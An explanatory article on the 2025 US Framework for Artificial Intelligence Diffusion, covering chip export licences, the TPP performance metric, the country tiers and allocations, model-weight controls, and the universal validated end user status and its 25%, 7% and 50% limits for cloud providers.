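# Privileged status for large American cloud providers under the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

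## Chip export licences and cloud companies before 2025

On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed it for some countries and companies. One of these relaxations, "universal validated end user" status, gave vetted companies from the United States and 18 close partners standing approval to equip data centres across most of the world. Critics objected that mainly Microsoft, Google and Amazon could use this status, and that other countries would have to rent their AI computing from those three. BIS never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025 and formally repealed it in November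 2026, in a new rule with its own exemption for American companies.

Much of the framework already existed by the end of 2024. BIS had a way of measuring chips, a test based on where a buyer has its headquarters, and an approval scheme for foreign data centres.

### Export licences and foreign-made chips

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The seller names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and the government approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Most American goods are exported without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods that can need one, and whether a sale does depends on the destination as well as the item. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

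A licence exception allows a seller to ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets the exception's conditions. When a seller does have to apply, BIS often states in advance whether it will normally approve the application (a "presumption of approval") or refuse it (a "presumption of denial").

Many advanced AI chips never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and they can go from there to a server assembler elsewhere in Asia and on to a data centre. American export law still applies to them, so a sale from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia can require US permission. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad is subject to US export controls if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every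 factory that can make a leading AI chip depends on American design software and production machines, so practically every such chip qualifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave chip factories a rule of thumb that an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, destined for a restricted country, very probably needs a licence unless the factory can establish otherwise.

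Controlling chips lets a government limit who can train the most advanced AI models. In the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that training such models takes large clusters of these chips, and that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. BIS was concerned about the models being used for military planning, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and help with chemical or biological weapons.

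### How the rules measure a chip

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in 2023 as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks consist largely of this step. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, then, the calculation is simple: take the datasheet figure for trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

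Nvidia's H100, which became the usual reference chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second according to its datasheet. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculate its TPP as 1,978.9 × 8 = 15,831, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits the H100 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same, which is why the formula includes bit length. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for matrices that contain many zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary ("dense") figure.

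A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control at 4,800 TPP. In BIS's examples, a chip reaches exactly this threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100 is just above the threshold at 4,992 TPP, and its successor, the H100, has more than three times the threshold.

A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the same control if its "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. BIS added this rule to stop buyers from getting round the TPP threshold by buying a larger number of smaller chips. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a performance density of 19.4.

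TPP is a crude measure. It is a theoretical peak claimed by the manufacturer, and Patel and colleagues put the highest rate an H100 can sustain in matrix multiplication at more than 25% below the advertised figure. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal for training. But it gives customs officers and lawyers a single number they can add up across a shipment. Dividing a total by 15,800 converts it to "H100-equivalents", the unit most people use to discuss the framework's limits. A limit fixed in TPP allows fewer chips each year as chips improve. On Patel and colleagues' conversions, one GB300, an Nvidia product from late 2025, uses up as much of a limit as about 3.8 H100s.

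### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment, and targeted China, including Macau. The stated aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance capabilities.

A year later BIS had found several gaps in the 2022 controls. Some chips below the limits were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. Chinese companies were also buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. In October 2023 BIS responded with a rule that introduced the TPP thresholds described above and made two other changes that matter more for cloud companies.

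The first was geographical. BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to three country groups it had drawn up for reasons of national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, but left out close allies on those lists. The requirement now covered much of the Middle East and Central Asia, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were on the missile list. BIS did not intend to stop sales there, and applications enjoyed a presumption of approval except for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. But sellers still had to apply, and Patel and colleagues point out that many buyers in these regions needed a licence for any quantity of chips. Malaysia was on none of the three lists, so an ordinary buyer there needed no licence.

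The second change was the headquarters test. From November 2023 a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needed a licence for these chips wherever it wanted to put them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to prevent Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. The rules had previously depended mostly on a chip's destination, but now the company's nationality mattered too, even for a data centre in Germany.

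In 2023, the test put companies from China and similar countries at a disadvantage but gave no other companies an advantage. An American cloud company that wanted to install H100s in Abu Dhabi needed a licence, just as an Emirati company did.

Data centres buy chips in large batches, from several suppliers, over years. If every sale to a Gulf data centre needs a new licence application, reviewed by several departments, the operator cannot plan, even if applications are nearly always approved. Since the 2000s, BIS had run a "validated end user" programme, in which it vets a buyer once and then lets suppliers ship to that buyer without a licence for each sale. The programme served buyers in China and India, including Chinese sites of the American firms AMD and Applied Materials. To address the data centres' problem, BIS issued a rule, effective 2 October 2024, that opened a version of the programme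 to data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except arms-embargoed countries (Federal Register, 2024).

An applicant had a good deal to disclose. The list included:

- current and potential customers, unless the law forbade naming them
- business ties to organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists
- physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff
- how much computing power each intended use would need
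- the suppliers of the data centre's other equipment

The host country's government also had to engage with the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about safe use. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decided whether to approve the application. If it did, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, and the operator went on a public list. The operator then had to report to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, how it used them and who its customers were, and had to admit American inspectors.

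BIS expected only about ten applications for validated status. Each approval covered one country, so an operator validated in the Emirates had to apply again for Saudi Arabia. The eligibility rules in the Federal Register did not reserve the status for American companies, so a Gulf operator with good security and a cooperative government could apply on the same terms as Microsoft. The framework changed both the one-country limit and the eligibility rules three months later.

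### Renting a chip instead of importing it

A customer can use cloud computing to train or run an AI model without moving any chips. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes cloud computing as a way for organisations to store and process data in data centres that a provider operates. The most basic form is infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents the servers and the network and runs its own software on them. Amazon launched the modern version of the business in 2006, followed by Google in 2008 and Microsoft in 2010.

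If a company in Kenya needs a thousand H100s for a month, it can buy them, in which case they cross a border and export law applies. It can instead rent them from a cloud company, sending its data over the internet to chips in Virginia or Frankfurt. Because this exports no chips to Kenya, the rental itself needed no chip licence under the rules in force at the end of 2024.

Customers whom BIS would never have allowed to buy export-controlled chips could also rent them. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to such chips outside China through various cloud companies. The headquarters test did not cover this, since it applied to Chinese companies that acquired chips and not to those that rented them. BIS knew about the gap, and in the 2023 rule it asked cloud providers what further regulation might be needed and how they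 would recognise a customer who was developing a dangerous model.

The owner of a data centre is useful to a regulator because it sees who the customers are and roughly how much computing each one uses, and can cut them off. A chip that BIS has licensed for sale to a foreign buyer is hard to get back, whereas a rented one is available only for as long as the owner agrees. The 2024 programme already made use of the owner's control. BIS did not require renters to have a licence, but one condition it said it might attach to an owner's validated status was a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

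That reasoning can easily lead to preferring some cloud providers over others. American courts can reach an American cloud company's headquarters, its executives and most of its assets. If BIS lets such companies build abroad freely and restricts everyone else, foreign customers can still get computing power, but on terms that Washington can influence, and the favoured companies earn the revenue. The customers' governments may see this arrangement as dependence.

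### Who the landlords are

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers because they run data centres at the largest scale. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 62% a year earlier and 61% two years earlier. Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which uses Synergy's data, put the combined share at 67% by the second quarter of 2026, a much faster rise than in the preceding two years.

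The cloud market grew from $68 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $107 billion two years later. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports $168 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with Google's share up three percentage points on the year and Amazon's down three.

Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are growing quickly from a small base. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, the best known, had entered the top ten cloud providers by the end of 2025 with more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue, up from almost none two years earlier. Its market share was still only a little over 1%.

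These shares cover all kinds of cloud infrastructure, from payroll databases to AI training, so they are an imperfect guide to who controls AI chips. A more relevant figure, from Ramzanali, is that the three hyperscalers operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. That figure counts sites regardless of size. It also includes the United States, where all three are based, so their share in Asia or the Gulf may be different.

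Outside the United States, data centres are often built by colocation operators, which put up the building, supply power and cooling, and lease space to tenants who install their own chips. These operators had large projects under way in several countries that the framework would later restrict. In Malaysia alone, Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in January 2025, as much as Meta had used to serve its entire worldwide traffic a year earlier. A tenant there could be Microsoft, a neocloud or a local company, and before 2025 American export law made little distinction between them unless the tenant came from China or another arms-embargoed country.

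## How the rule sorted countries and limited chip purchases

Under the framework, every export of a data-centre AI chip needed a licence by default, even a sale to Canada or Japan. The seller had to apply for one unless a licence exception covered the buyer or BIS had vetted the buyer in advance. BIS decided each application based on the destination country, the location of the buyer's headquarters and how much computing power BIS had already licensed for the destination.

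### A licence for every destination

The requirement applied to chips that were already under the strictest control (in most cases, those with at least 4,800 TPP) and to computers containing them. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that BIS also extended its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to all destinations. For example, a server assembled in Taiwan and sold to Brazil came under American export law, as one sold to Saudi Arabia already did.

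Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from particular countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was now concerned with large numbers going anywhere else. It worried that chips would reach China through theft, resale, or purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and thought some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. A worldwide requirement would also let the US government know where the chips were and who was using them. BIS also expected that by the end of the decade leading developers would build training clusters many times larger than any that then existed, and it wanted them in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse.

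BIS also saw reasons not to control exports too tightly. Foreign companies might find uses for AI that American firms would miss. American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, which BIS considered a national security interest. This gave BIS a security reason, separate from any commercial one, to let American companies expand overseas. In its fact sheet on the rule, the White House was blunter about the commercial side, saying it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

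The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication. Companies could use the new exceptions immediately but did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. BIS said that exports would count against its new country limits from January, but it planned to count them by adding up licences, which an ordinary buyer in Malaysia did not need until 15 May.

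### Tier 1: the United States and 18 partners

Twelve of the 18 partners were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for choosing them:

- The government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology.
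- The country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

BIS did not explain how it applied these criteria to any particular country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), another law firm's analysis, infers that American officials did not think any of the countries left out of Tier 1 had adopted strong enough export controls on AI chips. These countries included members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, and several complained. A government can respond to the first criterion by passing stricter laws, but the second is too vague for that, and BIS set out no procedure for a country to apply for Tier 1.

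A Tier 1 buyer could get chips without a licence through an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The chips had to go to a Tier 1 country, and both the buyer and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one. The buyer also had to sign a one-time certification agreeing not to pass the chips to prohibited users or, without BIS's permission, to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1. It also agreed not to rent out the chips to such companies for training the most advanced closed models, meaning unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If a buyer's total purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents, the seller had to send the certification to BIS.

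The White House described this treatment as "no restrictions", which was nearly true for a German carmaker equipping its own data centre. But the promise about renting limited what a German cloud company could sell to customers in other countries. The cloud company could rent chips to an Indian customer for running models or training smaller ones, but not for training a model above the threshold. Gibson Dunn presents such conditions as BIS's attempt to close the loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. If so, the Tier 1 certification closed only part of the loophole, because the promise covered only the largest training runs.

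A companion rule, published a day after the framework, added a condition to the exception. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the main data-centre chips qualified only if they came from a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. The condition mainly concerned chip factories, which might otherwise make controlled chips for a front company.

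### Tier 3: the existing bans

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips going to these countries, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them.

Covington's list of 23 embargoed countries includes Nicaragua but not Cyprus, while Gibson Dunn's includes Cyprus but not Nicaragua. Cyprus, a member of the European Union, would get a limited supply of chips under Covington's list and almost none under Gibson Dunn's.

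The changes for Tier 3 were small. BIS asked for more information from sellers using an existing exception for chips not meant for data centres, such as whether the buyer would combine them into a cluster. It also moved the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents into the new worldwide requirement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* recounts. When BIS later stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that it did.

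### Tier 2: small orders

Every other country was in Tier 2, a mixed group that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025).

The first way for a Tier 2 buyer to get chips was the small-order exemption, which BIS called Low Processing Performance (LPP). It allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. Subsidiaries shared one limit with their parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by setting up new ones. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, obtain a signed statement that the buyer was still under the limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days. The seller also had to notify BIS before making a single shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

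The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough for the exemption, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. This may well be true, but it doesn't mean that most chips were exempt, because one order from a large cloud company can contain more chips than hundreds of orders from universities.

BIS described the exempt quantities as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models, and a rough calculation supports this. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of this peak, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations. A buyer could use the exemption every year, but would have only about 5,100 H100-equivalents after three years.

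The exemption had no country-wide limit. Thirty unrelated buyers, each using it fully for a single year, could together import more than the country's entire allocation for 2025 to 2027. That would create thirty modest clusters with different owners, which worried BIS much less than one large cluster.

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 also had a small advantage. If such a company owned chips that another company would operate, it could count them against the operator's yearly limit instead of its own. An American company supplying chips to ten operators could in principle draw on ten limits. Owners from Tier 2 did not have this option.

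Two other exceptions covered trade that BIS did not want to obstruct. Chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, could go to any buyer without Tier 3 links. Private companies could import controlled chips to develop, manufacture or warehouse them, as long as they did not train AI models on them. The second exception protected the factories that assemble servers in Tier 2 countries, and their imports did not count against the country allocation.

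### The country allocation

Suppliers needed a licence to fill larger orders from Tier 2 buyers without validated status. BIS reviewed these licences with a presumption of approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents, which the White House rounded to 50,000. This allocation was for 2025 through 2027 combined. The total excluded chips imported before 2025, chips that had since broken or left the country, small orders, and purchases by validated companies.

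Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, so India could import no more than Luxembourg. BIS did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so an early applicant could take a large part of it. Hughes Hubbard & Reed compares the scheme to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War and warns that start-ups and other late applicants might find nothing left.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took some precautions against hoarding. A seller had to attach a purchase order or equivalent contract to its licence application, although the contract could depend on approval. BIS would generally license only the quantity in that contract, for one year. It also promised to publish running totals so buyers could see how much was left.

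After a country had used up its allocation, BIS would apply a "policy of denial" to further applications. The rule's introduction uses the looser phrase "presumption of denial" for the large quantities of chips needed to train advanced models, and Gibson Dunn repeats that phrase in its table. A presumption leaves an applicant some room to argue for an exception, while Perkins Coie takes a policy of denial to mean that BIS will refuse. The regulation sets no separate threshold for very large orders, so an order for 60,000 H100s would fail because it exceeded the country's allocation.

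BIS said the allocation would let buyers in these countries develop any model short of the frontier. This is plausible for one buyer with the whole allocation, since on the same assumptions as before, 49,900 H100s in one cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. But all of a country's unvalidated buyers, including banks and hospitals with no interest in training large models, had to share those chips. A local developer's chances of training such a model depended on how much of the allocation it could get or whether it could obtain validated status.

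A government could also get its country's allocation raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100-equivalents, in exchange for assurances to Washington about protecting the chips. The White House said these agreements aligned a country's efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. A seller whose application would exceed the allocation could give BIS the names of foreign officials to contact about an agreement. The list of countries with the higher allocation was empty when BIS published the rule.

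### What a fixed amount of TPP buys

BIS set these limits in TPP because a limit on the number of chips would treat weak and strong chips alike. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* makes this point about the rule as a whole.

Nvidia's GB300 is equal to about 3.8 H100s on the conversion by Patel and colleagues, or roughly 60,000 TPP. The same country allocation therefore bought far fewer of the newer chips:

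- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 H100s
- 790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200 GB300s

The small-order exemption similarly fell from about 1,700 chips a year to about 450.

The 13,200 newer chips have the same total TPP as the 49,900 older ones, and a buyer would probably prefer them. But BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several times over each year, so an allocation that stayed the same until the end of 2027 would be a shrinking fraction of what those developers used. The limit BIS set for validated companies from Tier 2 did rise over the same period. BIS left the allocations after 2027 open and would review them annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

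### Location and headquarters

The tiers are usually described as groups of countries. In applying them, BIS looked at both where the chips were going and where the buyer came from, which did not always match.

A Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt could not use the Tier 1 exception, because Germany is in Tier 1 but Poland is not. A German subsidiary would not qualify either, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The company could buy about 1,700 chips under the small-order exemption, and its supplier would need a licence for the rest. Covington and Perkins Coie both say that BIS would presume approval for chips going to a Tier 1 country.

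The regulation is less clear than this, because two consecutive paragraphs cover the Frankfurt data centre. The first presumes approval for any shipment to a Tier 1 country, while the second applies the country allocations to companies from outside Tier 1. The law firms' reading is more sensible, since Germany had no allocation to use up.

Suppose a German company wants the same 5,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia. It cannot use the Tier 1 exception either, because the chips are going to a Tier 2 country. Above the small-order limit its supplier needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes approval because the company is German. But BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that chips approved under a licence count against the host country's allocation. The German company would therefore draw on the same 790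 million TPP as its Malaysian competitors. Once that allocation was used up, one paragraph of the regulation would still presume approval for the German company while another would require BIS to refuse, and the regulation does not specify which takes priority.

| Buyer's headquarters | Data centre | Tier 1 exception | Licence above the small-order limit | Eligible to apply for universal status |
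|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Poland | Germany | No | Approval presumed, on the law firms' reading | No |
| Germany | Malaysia | No | Approval presumed; unclear after Malaysia's allocation runs out | Yes |
| Poland | Malaysia | No | Approval presumed until Malaysia's allocation runs out, then refusal | No |
| China | Any country | No | Refusal presumed | No |

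At first, the Polish and German companies each need a licence and will probably get it. The German company can also apply for universal status, which would free it from needing licences or a share of Malaysia's allocation. The Polish company can apply only for national status, one country at a time and with a ceiling in each.

### The weights of closed models

Headquarters mattered even more for the framework's second new control, which covered the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. BIS now required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control affected no existing model. BIS exempted models with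 published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best published one.

The Tier 1 exception for chips required both the buyer and the data centre to be in Tier 1. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could hold model weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met BIS's standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS would by default refuse companies headquartered elsewhere a licence for weights.

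The rule gave cloud companies from Tier 1 countries an advantage in hosting models. An American developer could run its best model from a Microsoft or Google data centre in São Paulo if the site was secure enough. It would need a licence to give the model's weights to a Brazilian cloud company, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected to refuse such licences. Brazilian customers could still use the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that, but they would be more likely to get it from a foreign provider.

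The rule restricted training more tightly, even for the favoured companies. A validated company needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside Tier 1. It could run finished models abroad, and could fine-tune them there if the fine-tuning used no more than a quarter of the operations in the original training. Under universal status, Microsoft could have served a frontier model from Malaysia, but would have had to train it in the United States or a partner country.

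BIS also warned cloud companies about customers from outside Tier 1 who trained such models on rented chips, including through American subsidiaries. If the customer sent the finished weights to its parent company abroad, the cloud company could be liable for helping to break the law. BIS told cloud companies to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and either to apply for a licence or to tell the customer that it needed one.

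BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers produced anywhere on controlled chips, so an Emirati company that trained a large enough model in Abu Dhabi would need American permission to send it to a data centre in India. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it, since foreign developers might not know about the rule or might not accept American authority over their models.

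## Universal status: what it allowed and what it required

Universal status would have let the German company in the earlier example equip data centres in Malaysia, or any other Tier 2 country, without licences. In return, the company would have had to limit how much of its computing power it placed abroad and meet conditions on ownership, suppliers, staff and security, set out in 19 numbered paragraphs.

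### Applying

A company could apply for universal status if either it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 1. The Tier 1 licence exception required both to be headquartered there. Read literally, the rules let a subsidiary headquartered in Dublin with a parent headquartered in India apply for universal status, even though it could not use the exception to equip a data centre in Dublin. BIS may not have intended this.

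The applicant had to be the company that owned the chips. Several companies often share the work of a data centre, with one owning the building, another guarding it and a third owning or running the servers. If the owner of the chips could not vouch for part of the operation, the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to name the company responsible and attach that company's signed certification. Any other company that operated the chips needed universal status too. (According to the rule's introduction, the operator needs only validated status of some kind, but the regulation specifies universal status.) An American owner could therefore rent a hall from a Malaysian landlord but could not hire a Malaysian company to run the chips, because that company was not eligible for universal status.

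The application listed the types of chips and equipment the company wanted and gave evidence that it could meet the conditions. It also had to describe:

- any dealings with governments or militaries in Tier 3
- a plan for keeping certain Chinese-made equipment out of the data centres and their supply chain
- the company's export-control training and compliance procedures

BIS required less of applicants for universal status than it had under the 2024 programme. They no longer had to list current and potential customers in the application or in later reports, though applicants for national status still did. They also no longer needed assurances from the host country's government. BIS did not explain these differences, but it may have reasoned that it could hold a company from the United States or a close partner to account without a host government's help.

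As under the 2024 programme, the decision fell to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve an applicant, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a more senior committee. The review committee has 30 days to decide once its members have the complete application. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count, so a decision could take much longer if the committee had many questions.

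BIS promised not to require anything beyond the 19 paragraphs for the original approval, but it could impose extra requirements on national applicants based on the risks of their location. A refusal carried no penalty, since the company could still apply for ordinary licences.

### What approval gave

Once BIS had approved a company, a single authorisation allowed suppliers to ship the approved items to its data centres in any country outside Tier 3 without a licence.

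The company's chips also did not count against the country allocation. BIS said this explicitly only for national status, but it follows for universal status because BIS counted only licensed chips. If Malaysia had used up its allocation in 2025, an American company with universal status could have kept building there while BIS refused large orders from its Malaysian competitors.

The company did have to give BIS 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new data centre. A company building from scratch would rarely have lost time to this, because construction usually takes longer than six months, but a company leasing a finished hall might have had to leave it empty. A company also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not mentioned before. BIS could respond by requiring licences for the moves or setting extra conditions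 for entering the new country. Even a company with universal status could therefore have to negotiate with BIS over, for example, its first site in Saudi Arabia.

Holders could use the chips at their own authorised sites or move them between those sites, but needed separate permission to sell them to a local company. They could also rent the chips out, but not for training the most advanced closed models for customers from outside Tier 1. BIS committed not to prohibit holders from renting out chips to run models, or from offering models over the internet, unless it introduced equivalent restrictions for computing inside the United States. This assurance was valuable to cloud companies because it meant a data centre in Brazil would not face tighter rules on everyday business than one in Virginia.

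### The 25%, 7% and 50% limits

BIS set three limits on where a company with universal status could put its AI computing power:

- no more than 25% of the total outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% of the total in any one country outside Tier 1
- for companies headquartered in the United States, no more than 50% of the total outside the United States

A company could put the maximum 7% of its total in each of three Tier 2 countries, which left 4% for a fourth. An American company that did this could put another 25% in partner countries such as Japan or Germany, and had to keep the remaining half at home. BIS was less strict on this point with companies from partner countries. A German company, for example, did not have to keep chips in Germany and could spread its whole fleet across Tier 1.

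BIS measured the limits against a total, which it defined as the combined TPP of all chips within the strictest control category that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents own. The total includes chips at home, which makes the limits generous to a company with a large domestic fleet. It also includes chips bought before 2025, although BIS left these out of the country allocations. Chips that a company designs for itself, as Google and Amazon do, count if they are powerful enough.

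Chips that a hyperscaler rents do not count toward its total. If it rents 50,000 H100s from a neocloud in Texas, those chips count toward the neocloud's total and do not raise the hyperscaler's limit abroad. Chips it rents from another company in Brazil do not count against that limit. The wording is less clear about sister companies (other subsidiaries of the same parent), which are neither parents nor subsidiaries of the applicant. A corporate group could probably avoid this ambiguity by having its top company apply.

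The foreign chips are themselves part of the total, which slightly complicates the arithmetic. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100-equivalents, all in the United States, and wants to add *x* in Brazil. The limit is

*x* ≤ 0.07 × (100,000 + *x*),

which gives *x* ≤ 7,527. Once the company reached the limit, every further chip in Brazil would require about 13 more of the same power in other countries.

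For a fleet of a given total size, the limits work out as follows, in H100-equivalents:

| Total fleet | One Tier 2 country (7%) | All Tier 2 countries (25%) | Outside the United States, American companies only (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 24,300 | 1,700 | 6,075 | 12,150 |
| 100,000 | 7,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 713,000 | 49,900 | 178,250 | 356,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

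The second and fourth rows are the sizes at which the 7% limit equals a limit on companies without the status. For the small-order exemption and then the country allocation, the calculations are

- 26,900,000 ÷ 0.07 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 24,300
- 790,000,000 ÷ 0.07 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 713,000

A company with a fleet of more than about 713,000 H100-equivalents could place more computing power in India than all of India's unvalidated buyers together could import under licence by the end of 2027. With a fleet of a million, it could place 40% more. A company with 100,000 could place only about a seventh as much as those buyers' allocation, but other buyers could not use up any of its share.

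A company with fewer than about 24,300 H100-equivalents could have fewer chips in a single country under the status than an ordinary buyer could import in one year without a licence. With 10,000, it could have had 700 in Malaysia, whereas without the status it could have imported about 1,700 there in the first year alone. It could not hold the status and then use the exemption to exceed 7%, because the limits applied to all the chips a company owned, however it had obtained them. The status compared better for a company that wanted to build in several countries, because the exemption was a single yearly amount for each buyer wherever the chips went. For such a company, the 25% limit allowed more chips than a year's exemption if its fleet was above about 6,800.

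Universal status gave almost nothing to a company that did most of its business in Tier 2. To run 20,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia under universal status, a neocloud from a Tier 1 country would have needed about 286,000 in total, with about 266,000 of them outside Malaysia. A hyperscaler with a large American business might already own that many elsewhere, but a start-up planning to serve only Southeast Asia would not.

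The limits also had the advantage of growing with the company, whereas the country allocation was fixed. Because they were percentages of the company's total computing power, a company that doubled its fleet, or replaced its chips with ones twice as powerful, could place twice as much computing power in each Tier 2 country without asking BIS.

A company could exceed a limit by retiring chips elsewhere. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents, including 7,000 in Brazil, and retired 20,000 old ones in the United States, its share in Brazil would rise from 7% to 8.75%. BIS worded the limits as a ban on transferring or installing more than the permitted share, so it is unclear whether the company would have had to remove chips or only stop adding them. BIS specified two measurement dates a year for the 50% limit, 1 February and 1 August, but none for the other two limits.

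The percentage limits alone would not have prevented frontier training in Tier 2. On the assumptions used earlier for the country allocation, a single cluster of 70,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The only barrier would have been the separate requirement to get BIS's permission.

### Ownership, partners and suppliers

The 19 paragraphs are in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The geographic limits and the 60-day notice applied only to universal status, and the other requirements applied to both universal and national status. An applicant first had to show that it could run large data centres securely, comply with export law and respect human rights. An applicant with no track record could submit a credible plan instead, which helped newer companies.

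Neither the company nor any parent or subsidiary could have ties, including research agreements, to organisations that the export rules class as military or military-intelligence end users. Ownership or influence from a Tier 3 country disqualified the company, and BIS meant to assess this by the standards the US government uses for contractors that handle classified information. BIS would also consider the company's finances, its managers' connections and any history of unauthorised technology transfer.

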